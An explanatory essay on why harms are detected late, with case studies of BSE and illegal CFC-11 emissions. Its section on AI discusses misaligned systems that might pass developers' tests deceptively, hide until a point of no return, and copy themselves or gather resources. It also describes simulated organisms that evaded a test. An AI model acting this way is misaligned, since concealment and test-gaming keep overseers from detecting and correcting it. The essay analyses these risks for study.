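# Why catastrophes are detected late: physical delay, slow measurement and concealment

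## Three reasons a growing danger goes unnoticed

Epidemics, pipe leaks and frauds usually go on for some time before anyone who could stop them finds out. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a harmful process until someone able to act recognises it. Its length matters most for harms that grow, because people who could have contained a harm in its first week may be unable to in its tenth. A detection delay can have three kinds of cause, which call for different remedies.

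*Passive delay* is the part caused by incubation or physical inertia, when the harm is under way but has no visible effect yet. Someone who catches a cold on Monday usually feels well until Wednesday. *Measurement delay* is the part caused by people measuring rarely, in too few places or with the wrong instrument, or leaving their records unread. A household that reads its water meter once a year learns in December about a pipe that began to leak in February. *Adversarial delay* is the part caused by an agent (a person, an organisation, possibly a machine) that acts to avoid detection. For example, a cashier might take money from the till and alter the receipts so that the day's total still matches the cash.

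Most real delays have more than one of these causes. Suppose the leaking pipe runs under the floor of a rented flat. Water soaks into the boards for some weeks before a stain appears, the landlord inspects only twice a year, and a tenant who fears losing the deposit lays a rug over the stain the day before the visit. It would be hard to work out afterwards how many weeks each cause added. The causes also interact, because the rug works only if the landlord visits rarely and gives notice. Concealment is easiest where few people are looking, so poor measurement tends to lengthen the delay from concealment as well as adding a delay of its own.

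### The arithmetic of growth

Many dangers grow, at least for a while, in proportion to their own size. Each infected person infects others; a borrower who pays old debts with new loans needs a larger loan each time. Such a quantity has a *doubling time*, T. If the detection delay is L, then by the time anyone notices the danger it has multiplied by

2^(L/T).

When a danger grows exponentially, the growth factors from successive delays multiply. For example, a danger that doubles every 10 days will double during 10 days of incubation, double again during 10 days of slow reporting, and quadruple during 20 days of concealment. By then it will be 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 times its original size.

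Whether growth by a factor of 16 is a disaster depends on how much the danger could grow before it became unstoppable. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose the danger reaches this point at 100 times the size at which a perfect test could first have detected it. Growth by a factor of 100 takes T × log₂(100), or 10 × 6.64, which is about 66 days. The delay takes up 40 of them, leaving 26 for deciding what to do and doing it. On the day of discovery, the danger is only 16 per cent of the fatal size, but fewer than three doublings away from it.

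The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the danger doubled every 5 days, it would grow 256-fold during the 40-day delay, and the point of no return would have passed on day 33, a week before anyone knew. If it doubled every 20 days, it would grow only fourfold, and more than 90 days would remain. Raising the point of no return from 100 times to 1,000 times adds only 33 days in the original example, less than the 40-day delay.

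This is a crude model. Doubling times change, usually because whatever is growing runs short of something, and two delays that run at the same time should count only once. Some harms do not double at all. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined an automatic bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Doubling that delay would only double the stock, whereas doubling the delay in the earlier example would increase the danger by a factor of 256 instead of 16.

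In the formula, ten days of incubation do as much damage as ten days of paperwork or ten days of lying. The causes still need separating because they respond differently to attempts to shorten the delay. Doctors can estimate the length of incubation from past cases, and it stays roughly the same whatever the health service does, although a blood test may find an infection before symptoms appear. More money and staff make reporting faster. The 20 days of concealment are how long an agent hid from one particular set of inspectors, and the agent may behave differently once the inspectors improve.

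### Wiener's two devils

Ten years before the article with the bottle factory, Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, distinguished difficulties that react to the investigator from those that do not. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the book presented to general readers. He describes the scientist as playing a game against disorder and asks whether the opponent is a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaeans believed that good and evil were rival powers at war. Augustine, who had been a Manichaean before he became a Christian bishop, came to hold that evil was merely the absence of good.

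Wiener's Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win. He keeps his methods secret and changes them if he sees that we have begun to work them out. He also bluffs, and Wiener takes from the mathematician John von Neumann the point that bluffing in poker does more than win individual hands. It also keeps the other players from reading every bet with certainty. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of our own ignorance. Discovering his methods may take all our effort, but he does not then change them. Wiener considers nature a devil of this second kind, and contrasts its "passive resistance" with the "active resistance of an opponent".

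He concluded from this that a physicist's best moments decide how well the work goes, because a physicist can repeat an experiment for years without fear that nature will learn the method and counter it. Chess players depend more on their worst moments, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake.

The same difference affects how much evidence a clean test result provides. If a test finds a certain fault half the time, and the fault is present, ten independent runs will all miss it about one time in a thousand. This calculation doesn't hold when the test is of a person who wants to pass and has worked out what the examiner looks for. All ten runs can then miss the problem for the same reason, so the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first.

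The idea had a military background. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, describes Wiener's wartime work on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be, while the pilot swerved. The device recorded the plane's recent movements and predicted the next ones. Data from one pilot was little use for predicting another, and Wiener never got the predictions to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. The problem combined a physical delay with deliberate evasion, and the evasion would have mattered much less if the shells had arrived at once.

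Wiener argued that a scientist who treated nature as a cheat would spend most of the time guarding against tricks that nobody was going to play, and he blamed the "detective-mindedness" of scientific administrators for much fruitless research. Anyone dividing a budget between more sensors and more investigators risks wasting money by investigating a natural process as if someone were hiding it, but also risks false reassurance by treating deliberate concealment as a natural process.

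### Satan's computer and Murphy's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) draws the same distinction for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which cash machines, television decoders or computers on a network establish who is who. It contrasts Murphy's computer, which fails at random and is named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will, with Satan's computer, a network that an adversary controls and that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

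Satellite television provides an example. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder a signal to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked only this signal. A faulty chip would have lost messages of every kind, and the viewer would probably have complained.

Anderson and Needham report that mistakes in protocols of this sort were slow to come to light, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. In a protocol that Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published in 1982, Alice invents a temporary key for talking to Bob, adds the time, signs the package and locks it so that only Bob can open it. Nothing inside the signed package names Bob, so he can open it, lock it again for Charlie and send it on. Charlie sees Alice's genuine signature and will take Bob for Alice until the time stamp expires. This flaw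 went unnoticed for twelve years, and a comparable one in a protocol that Needham had helped to design in 1978 went unnoticed for seventeen. Adding the names of the parties to the messages fixed both.

Those twelve and seventeen years were measurement delay, which the definitions above describe as the use of the wrong instrument. The flaws matter only if somebody cheats, but nobody had concealed them, and the designers had published their protocols in full for any expert to read. The Denning–Sacco protocol works every time among honest users, so running it more often would never have exposed the problem. Someone had to read the messages as a cheat would. The possibility of an adversary can thus lengthen a delay before any adversary has acted, because it makes some faults dangerous even though they never show up in normal operation.

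Ross Anderson, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, later described security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance". These three threats roughly match the three kinds of delay. Malice corresponds fairly well to concealment, and error to slow measurement. Mischance fits physical delay less well, since an incubation period is quite regular and involves no accident.

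### The claim about AI

Writers often explain the risks of advanced AI by comparing them to something familiar, such as the early spread of COVID-19, the further warming that past emissions will cause, or the failure of a bank. The thesis to be tested is that these comparisons are not equally good, because insolvent banks and misaligned AI systems might conceal the danger they pose, whereas pathogens and greenhouse gases do not. If so, comparing AI to epidemics or climate change may mislead readers into thinking that better instruments and more frequent measurements would be enough to detect the danger.

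A *misaligned* AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. This can happen by accident. Developers train a modern system until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and it may perform well for reasons they did not have in mind.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith states the thesis for AI most clearly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it is not trying to spread, and planes and nuclear plants never try to appear safer than they are. An AI system that could plan and understood its own situation might try to. If passing its developers' tests would help it achieve a goal, it would have a reason to pass them, and good results would then reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. Carlsmith presents this as possible in principle and leaves open whether systems will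 behave that way. He also names computer security as the nearest existing parallel, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the adversarial relationship "unique to AI", which seems too strong given the satellite pirates.

A capable misaligned system has to be detected before the point of no return because it may become harder to stop over time. It could copy itself or acquire money and influence, so Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory is a better analogy than a plane crash, whose damage does not spread. An off switch does not guarantee that people will stop the system in time. Wiener warned in 1960 that with a machine that works faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Unlike a virus, an agent that knew where the point of no return lay could aim to stay hidden until then. In the example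 above, incubation and reporting already take up 20 days, so 46 days of concealment would be enough.

The thesis's dividing line may not be exactly right, partly because misalignment need not involve hiding. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach and sort AI risks partly by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, so ordinary testing works well against them. They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and expressly include systems that don't try to conceal anything. They add that real cases will often mix the categories.

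Pathogens are also hard to classify. Wiener made an exception for them because, just as doctors seem to have beaten a germ, it may mutate in a way that looks like a deliberate countermove. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the same thing happened in a computer simulation. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms from replicating faster, so he had the program measure every new mutant in a separate test environment and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. Soon the population consisted of organisms that stopped replicating during the test and resumed afterwards. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms that spread next only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so they passed some of the tests by luck.

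The test had removed the variants it could detect and left the others to multiply, without any intent on the part of those organisms. This process can be called *selection for undetectability*. It resembles adversarial delay in that the defender's own test causes it.

The last doubt concerns AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous failures of present AI systems escape notice mainly because evaluators examine single outputs, while problems build up in stored memory, in the tools a system uses and in organisations where nobody is clearly responsible. Those failures would belong under measurement delay, and would compare well with an under-monitored gas or an epidemic with too little testing.

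## Mad cow disease: a delay set by incubation

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread in Britain because cattle ate feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The infectious agent is a *prion*, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. An infected cow looks healthy for years, then becomes nervous and has trouble moving its hind legs. People who ate infected beef could develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal. Of the delays in this report, the delay in detecting BSE comes closest to being purely physical, although slow measurement and some secrecy played a part.

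### From the first sick cows to the human link

Vets first identified BSE in 1986. They later recognised some cases from 1985 and had probably missed others before that, according to *The emergence of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and related diseases* (1998). In July 1988 the government banned cattle feed made from the remains of cattle and sheep, but the number of cases kept rising until 1992. By the end of 1997 farmers and vets had reported more than 170,000 cases, and about two thirds of British dairy herds had had at least one.

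Incubation explains most of the gap between the ban and the peak. Cattle with classical BSE most often fall ill at five or six years old, according to *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*, a 2026 report for the European Food Safety Authority. For much of the time before they fall ill, no test can find any sign of the disease. Calves born in 1987, the last full year before the ban, turned five in 1992.

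On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. Doctors had been referring suspected cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease to a national surveillance unit, the NCJDRSU in Edinburgh, since May 1990. The unit's official count, *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), records the first three deaths from the variant form in 1995. People had been eating infected beef since the 1980s at the latest, but the announcement came less than 15 months after the first of these deaths, so slow measurement can explain only a small part of the delay.

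### How back-calculation works

Epidemiologists can estimate how many animals caught a disease in past years from the number falling ill now, provided they know how long the disease takes to appear. This is called *back-calculation*. Let I(s) be the number of animals infected in year s, and f(k) the fraction of them that fall ill k years later. The number of new cases in year t is then

C(t) = I(t−1) × f(1) + I(t−2) × f(2) + I(t−3) × f(3) + …

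Farmers and vets report C, and earlier cases or experiments provide f. That leaves I to work out.

In a hypothetical disease, a quarter of infected animals fall ill after four years, half after five and a quarter after six. Infections double every year until a ban stops them at the end of Year 5, the year vets see the first cases.

| Year | New infections | Animals falling ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 |
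| 2 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 |
| 7 | 0 | 900 |
| 8 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 9 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 11 | 0 | 1,600 |

An epidemiologist sees only the cases in the right-hand column and has to work out the infections in the middle column from them. The 100 animals that fall ill in Year 5 must be the quarter of those infected in Year 1 that fell ill soonest, so 400 animals were infected in Year 1. Half of those 400 fall ill in Year 6, accounting for 200 of that year's 400 cases. The other 200 must be the first quarter of the animals infected in Year 2 to fall ill, so 800 were infected that year. Repeating this step gives the infections for each later year.

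By the end of Year 5, vets have seen 100 sick animals, but 12,400 have caught the disease. The ban stops all new infections, yet cases keep rising for five more years. Until Year 10, case numbers would be the same if everyone had ignored the ban, because no animal infected after Year 5 would yet have fallen ill. Back-calculation therefore can't show before then that the ban has worked.

Small errors also grow as the calculation moves forward. Ten extra cases in Year 5 would raise the estimate of infections in Year 1 by 40, lower the estimate for Year 2 by 80 and raise the estimate for Year 3 by 120. Epidemiologists therefore usually fit a smooth curve of infections to all the case numbers together instead of solving year by year.

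For real cattle, the formula must also account for slaughter, because most infected animals die or are slaughtered before they show signs of disease. If only one in four lived long enough to fall ill, the true number of infections would be four times the number in the table. Epidemiologists published a back-calculation of the British cattle epidemic in August 1996. Such estimates still vary a good deal. About 180,000 cattle visibly fell ill, but *Animal TSEs and public health*, a 2018 review, gives one estimate of 400,000 infected animals entering the human food chain and another of more than a million.

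The same kind of model suggests the epidemic began well before 1986. *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) cites back-calculations indicating that cattle may have been falling ill, and infected meat reaching consumers, for several years before anyone identified the disease. Any cows that fell ill in those years had finished incubating, so the time vets took to notice them counts as measurement delay.

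### Forecasting the human deaths

The human epidemic was much harder to forecast, because nobody knew f. *Predicting the CJD epidemic in humans* (Cousens, Vynnycky and colleagues, 1997) was an early attempt, made when doctors had confirmed only 14 cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the victims had caught the disease at the same time. If the 14 were the fastest tenth to fall ill, there would eventually be 140 cases. If they were the fastest thousandth, there would be 14,000. The 14 cases gave little indication of which total was closer to the truth. Even if everyone reported honestly and doctors found every patient, the forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

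Published forecasts differed by even more than that. Dealler (1998), in *Predictions of the incidence of new variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, found that various methods gave totals from below 1,000 to above 1,000,000. The Independent reported one early forecast of a likely 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, possibly spread over 30 years. Peter Smith, who had worked on the forecast and advised the government on BSE, warned that a clear picture might take up to four years to emerge.

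The forecasts fell as the years passed without a surge. In January 2000 researchers at Oxford calculated a maximum of 14,000 cases if the rate rose no further for another year, according to Farmers Weekly's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000). Deaths rose from 15 in 1999 to 28 in 2000, but that was the peak. After about a hundred people had died, a back-calculation from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine suggested that the total might be less than a few thousand, as Just Food reported. innovations-report's *BSE's epidemic proportions* describes a model that assumed incubation took about 17 years and predicted about 205 victims, with a 95 per cent chance of no more than 403. Simon Cousens, whose own team had recently estimated that there could be thousands, said he was surprised that anyone could be so certain.

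Later events confirmed the lower figures. Using deaths up to the end of 2002, researchers at Imperial College London predicted between 40 and 100 more, Times Higher Education reported. The official count has since risen by 57, to 178 in February 2025. The last death was in 2016, and no known patient is still alive. *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease surveillance in Spain, 1993–2021* (De Pedro-Cuesta, García López and colleagues, 2026) reports 233 deaths worldwide, in 12 countries, up to July 2024.

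From what was known in 1997, a very large epidemic was possible and only time could rule it out, so it would be unfair to call the early forecasters alarmists. Not enough time has passed even now to rule out a late second wave. In its report on a 2006 study of kuru, a prion disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating their dead, Medical News Today gives incubation periods of 50 to 60 years. The researchers thought that BSE might take even longer in humans, because a disease that crosses from another species can be slower to develop. For someone who ate infected beef in 1985, 50 years will not have passed until 2035.

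### Silent carriers

The main reason to take a second wave seriously comes from tissue removed during surgery. In people with vCJD, abnormal prion protein collects in the appendix and tonsils before it reaches the brain, so pathologists could look for carriers without symptoms by testing tissue removed for other reasons.

The first survey of this kind covered operations from 1995 to 1999 and found 3 positive samples among 12,674. The second, which Gill and others published in 2013, found 16 among 32,441 appendixes from people born between 1941 and 1985. That is about one person in 2,000, a far larger share than has fallen ill.

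Gill and colleagues conducted a third survey as a control. They tested appendixes removed before 1980 and others from people born in 1996 or later, expecting almost no positives because neither group should have eaten much infected beef, if any. They found 7 positives among 29,516 samples, a lower rate than in the second survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small share of people may always have had abnormal prion protein in the appendix, for reasons unconnected with cattle. Or people may have begun eating infected beef in the late 1970s and continued into the late 1990s. Gill and colleagues find neither explanation entirely satisfactory. They add that, given how few people have fallen ill, possibly none of the carriers ever will.

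Genetics may explain some of the difference. People inherit two copies of the prion protein gene, and at one position each copy carries one of two variants, M or V. Of 161 patients whose genes doctors had analysed, 160 had two copies of M, according to the NCJDRSU's *Twenty Sixth Annual Report 2017* (2024). The V variant was more common among the positive appendixes in the first two surveys than in the general population. People with V may be incubating the disease more slowly, or they may carry the protein without harm. Nobody can follow up the carriers to find out which, because the testers made every sample anonymous.

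Carriers could also infect others through blood or surgical instruments. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, a 2025 forecast, counts three people who fell ill after a transfusion, and none infected since 1999, when Britain began removing white cells from all donated blood.

### Did officials hide the danger?

Ministers and civil servants spent years telling the public that beef was safe, which is an obvious objection to calling this delay passive. The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* summarised its findings as saying that the government had misled the public for years with a policy of "sedation".

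The BSE Inquiry (2000) itself was more lenient, concluding that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because officials sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote. Their campaign of reassurance was meant to prevent an alarmist overreaction, but the inquiry called it a mistake. The government had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE might behave differently from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, but it never told the public that human infection had come to seem more likely. Some of its statements also did not mention that beef was safe only if abattoirs and others followed the precautions.

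The inquiry found that the Ministry of Agriculture kept the disease secret from the public for about six months after vets identified it. According to The Independent's account of the report, this secrecy delayed the collection of data on how far BSE had spread. The epidemic was growing, so an earlier feed ban would have spared many cattle. But cattle had probably been catching the disease for years before vets identified it, and the secrecy doesn't explain that earlier delay.

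Official reassurance made shoppers slower to recognize that beef might be dangerous. Franker statements might have led some of them to give it up before 1996. Reassurance cannot have done much to delay the discovery that people were dying of BSE, since the first deaths came only in 1995, and the inquiry found that scientists made the link as early as was reasonably possible. It probably did more harm by increasing people's exposure to BSE. Officials who doubted that BSE threatened human life applied the precautions less rigorously, and the government did not explain the possible risk to the people who had to carry them out.

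*BSE: Feed firms flouted offal ban* (Driver, 2000) reports that some feed companies deliberately kept selling cattle feed containing banned offal, and that thousands more animals caught BSE as a result. The companies had little need to conceal the effects, because the animals would not fall ill for years.

### How far looking harder can help

More vigilance would have caught the sick cows of the early 1980s, and more openness would have saved months in 1987, but neither would have made an infected person fall ill sooner. The surveillance unit had been looking for unusual cases for nearly five years before the first vCJD death. A better test can shorten the undetected period somewhat. *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD*, a 2017 review, notes that abnormal protein can show up in the appendix at least two years before symptoms. But two years is a small part of a 17-year undetected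 period, and surgeons do not remove healthy people's appendixes for testing.

A long incubation can also make it impossible to trace how an animal was infected. In August 2026 officials confirmed classical BSE in a cow in south-west Scotland (*Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway*, Case, 2026). After months of enquiries, investigators could not establish how it had caught the disease (*Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case*, FarmingUK, 2026). The cow had probably been infected years earlier.

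Forecasts based on the incubation of past cases can still be used when inspectors change their methods. The report for the European Food Safety Authority uses back-calculation to predict how many BSE cases European testing will detect in cattle up to 2029, and to estimate how many it would detect if vets tested only older animals. This is possible because the testing rules don't affect how long a cow takes to fall ill.

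## The banned gas CFC-11: few monitoring stations and secret producers

Greenhouse gases are among the dangers that do not conceal themselves, as the thesis under test holds, but the people who make them sometimes have a reason to conceal their production. From about 2013, illegal producers caused the release of thousands of tonnes a year of CFC-11, which every country had agreed to stop making, and nobody reported any of it.

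CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a gas that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. It warms the climate, and high in the atmosphere it releases chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet rays. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end production by 2010. They had reported making almost none since 2006.

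### A decline that slowed down

The first sign came from air samples taken at remote sites, where the air has had time to mix. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

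A simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes and removes CFC-11 at a known rate converted the measured concentrations into emissions. Estimated emissions rose from 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent.

A change in the winds could also have slowed the decline without any new emissions, because CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere and winds carry air up there and back. Two observations counted against this. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by half. Also, from 2013 the autumn readings at Mauna Loa in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases, in air that had passed over eastern Asia. When the researchers ran detailed simulations with constant emissions, the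 gap between the hemispheres did not widen, and the concentration fell faster than it really had. They concluded that changing winds might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it.

Unreported production was the most likely source of the gas. Faster leaks from old foam could also have raised emissions, but only if the share leaking each year had doubled over 15 years. If demolition were releasing the gas, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling.

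### Why new emissions barely show

CFC-11 lasts for about half a century in the air, so decades of past emissions are still there. The whole atmosphere contains about 1.78 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), and one mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. One part per trillion is therefore 1.78 × 10⁸ moles, or about 24,500 tonnes. The extra emissions come to

13,000 ÷ 24,500 ≈ 0.53 ppt a year.

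The air already held about 232 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or 5.7 million tonnes. A year of new emissions added less than 0.25% to that.

Nor did the total go up. Natural processes remove CFC-11 in proportion to how much there is, and with the lifetime of 57.5 years that Montzka and colleagues used, they were removing more than all the world's sources put in:

| Parts per trillion | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 |
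|---|---|---|
| Average in the air (approximate) | 247 | 232 |
| Added by emissions each year | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Removed each year | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Calculated yearly change | −2.1 | −1.3 |

This single-box calculation gives a smaller slowdown than the measured one, partly because newly emitted gas reaches ground stations before it has spread through the upper atmosphere. But it shows why nobody saw an alarming rise. The concentration kept falling every year, as the treaty intended, and the only sign of trouble was that it fell more slowly. The yearly rate of decline also normally varied by about 0.3 ppt, so an extra 0.5 ppt in a single year would not have been convincing evidence of a problem.

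Foam delays the signal further. Manufacturers use CFC-11 to form the bubbles in foam, and much of the gas stays inside them for decades. In 2008 existing products and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes, of which a little under 4 per cent escaped each year. New foam also traps the gas, so emissions in the first few years would have been only part of what the illegal producers made.

As the old foam emptied, the decline in CFC-11 should have become 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, but it did not. Montzka and colleagues treat this earlier anomaly as a gap in the understanding of CFC-11 and do not attribute it to illegal production. Still, it leaves uncertain when the illegal production began, and therefore how long it went undetected.

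### Finding the factories

Once people knew what to look for, they found users of CFC-11 quickly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018) on 9 July, less than eight weeks after the article on the slower decline. The group's researchers had posed as buyers and spoken to Chinese producers and traders. According to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*, they contacted 25 firms that made foam or its ingredients and found 18 using CFC-11, in ten provinces. UPI (2018) reported that factory owners and operators said CFC-11 was cheap and that they knew it was illegal.

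The 25 firms were not a random sample, so 18 out of 25 is a poor estimate of the share of the industry that was cheating. A salesman might also claim to stock whatever a customer seems to want. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* describes firmer evidence that the agency published in November 2018. Independent laboratory tests had found CFC-11 in foam samples from firms it had investigated.

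Neither the remote stations nor the interviews could show how much of the world's increase came from China. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in May 2019, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration of CFC-11 there jumps whenever polluted air from the mainland passes over. Researchers can use computer models of the winds to trace where each plume came from and work out how much gas each region must have released to produce the observed jumps.

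Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia detected no comparable increase nearby. The rest of the increase may have come from other parts of China or from countries that no station covered.

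China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The ministry's own investigations had already found some illegal production and use, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Takes Action on Illegal CFC-11 Production and Use Following EIA Report*.

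NOAA (2021), the American agency where Montzka works, announced that global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, about the level before 2012. A companion study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), again used the measurements from Gosan and Hateruma, and estimated the region's 2019 emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, no higher than before 2013.

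The global figure fell along with the regional one, which would not have happened if the producers had simply moved out of range of the two stations. The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese crackdown caused the fall, although atmospheric measurements can't prove why a factory stopped.

### How much of the delay was concealment?

A little over five years passed between the start of 2013 and the publication of the first article. Review and publication took the last six months. The three causes overlap too much to divide the rest of the time among them.

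The physical delay depends on where people measure. At a remote station, it takes years to distinguish new CFC-11 from the 5.7 million tonnes of old gas. A station a few hundred kilometres downwind of the source can detect a plume within days because the plume stands out above the old gas. The only CFC-11 that no air sampler can detect is the gas trapped in foam.

Measurement was slow partly because so few stations stood downwind of the sources. An article in The Conversation (2019) on the work by Rigby and colleagues noted shortcomings in the networks for detecting regional emissions and argued that more stations would expose future violations sooner. But the jumps in CFC-11 recorded at existing stations in Korea and Japan had been growing since 2012, about six years before Rigby and colleagues published an estimate of emissions from those data. Some of the delay therefore came from the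 time people took to analyse the data, and more stations alone would not have removed that part.

The producers evaded inspectors and reported nothing. Countries report production to the treaty's secretariat every year, so honest reports would have revealed the new output within a year or two. A well-placed station with someone promptly studying its data might have revealed it about as quickly. Most of the five-year delay therefore counts as both adversarial delay and measurement delay, since removing either cause would probably have prevented it.

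The firms don't seem to have been very secretive. Space Daily's *Chinese foam industry responsible for rise in CFC-11 emissions* quotes an investigator who found them "quite blasé" about confirming what was in their product. They had to be fairly open with customers, because they could not sell a cheap illegal ingredient without telling buyers they had it. They deceived officials who relied on reports, but not the first outsiders known to have tried to buy from them.

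The delay did not do much harm, because the damage grew roughly in proportion to time, like the unsold stock in Wiener's bottle factory, rather than doubling repeatedly. Five years at 13,000 tonnes a year adds up to 65,000 tonnes, just over 1 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the air. More will leak from the foam. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty, and it ended well before it could undo the treaty's effect on the ozone layer.

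### A measurement the hider cannot alter

The producers could leave their output out of the reports and hide it from inspectors, but they could not change the air samples from Mauna Loa. Making foam with CFC-11 releases some of the gas, and the wind carries it past instruments the producers do not control. They could keep new emissions out of the measurements only by stopping them, which was the aim of the treaty.

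The researchers were therefore dealing with nature, which, unlike the other of Wiener's two devils, does not set out to deceive. Each extra year of air samples made the result more certain, while an extra year of reports declaring no production would have added almost nothing.

This approach works best if the hidden activity always leaves a trace and the hider controls neither the trace nor the instrument that measures it. It also requires a good estimate of what the reading would be if everyone were honest. CFC-11 was a favourable case because the ban had ended the legal production that could have masked illegal production. Old foam was the only large source left, and its leakage should have been shrinking.

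Measurements that are harder to evade tend to be less informative about the source. All emissions add to the global average, but the average reveals little about who is responsible. A regional station can narrow the source down to a province or two, but a producer who knows where the station is can build somewhere else. The regional measurements did not identify any individual factory, so people had to pose as customers to do that.

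### HFC-23: a gap that everyone knows about

Those conditions are less favourable for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. It forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of plastics. Factories may legally make HCFC-22 as an ingredient, but the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, requires countries to destroy the HFC-23 "to the extent practicable".

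The factories reported emitting 1,003 tonnes of it in 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). With estimates for all other known industrial sources, the total is between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. Measurements of the air imply emissions of 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes. The factories reported generating 23,809 tonnes before destroying any, so by their figures only about 4 per cent escaped. If they were responsible for the whole discrepancy, about half would have escaped.

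The measured figure comes from scientists preparing the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, which the treaty's scientific panel issues every few years. The latest edition's executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) traces the discrepancy between reported and measured emissions back to 2015. The two had agreed well for the previous 20 years, but diverged when a few developing countries began reporting that they were destroying much more of the gas. Air measurements at Gosan suggest that eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the global gap.

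Some factories may be releasing HFC-23 that they claim to destroy. But measured emissions were also several times the reported figure in north-western Europe, although the amounts were tiny, and lower than reported in Australia. Such gaps can come from lies, but also from bad estimates or a source that nobody has thought of. A sustained rise in CFC-11 emissions was suspicious in itself because almost no new production was legal. Factories that make HCFC-22, however, are expected to produce some HFC-23, and the dispute is over how much of it escapes.

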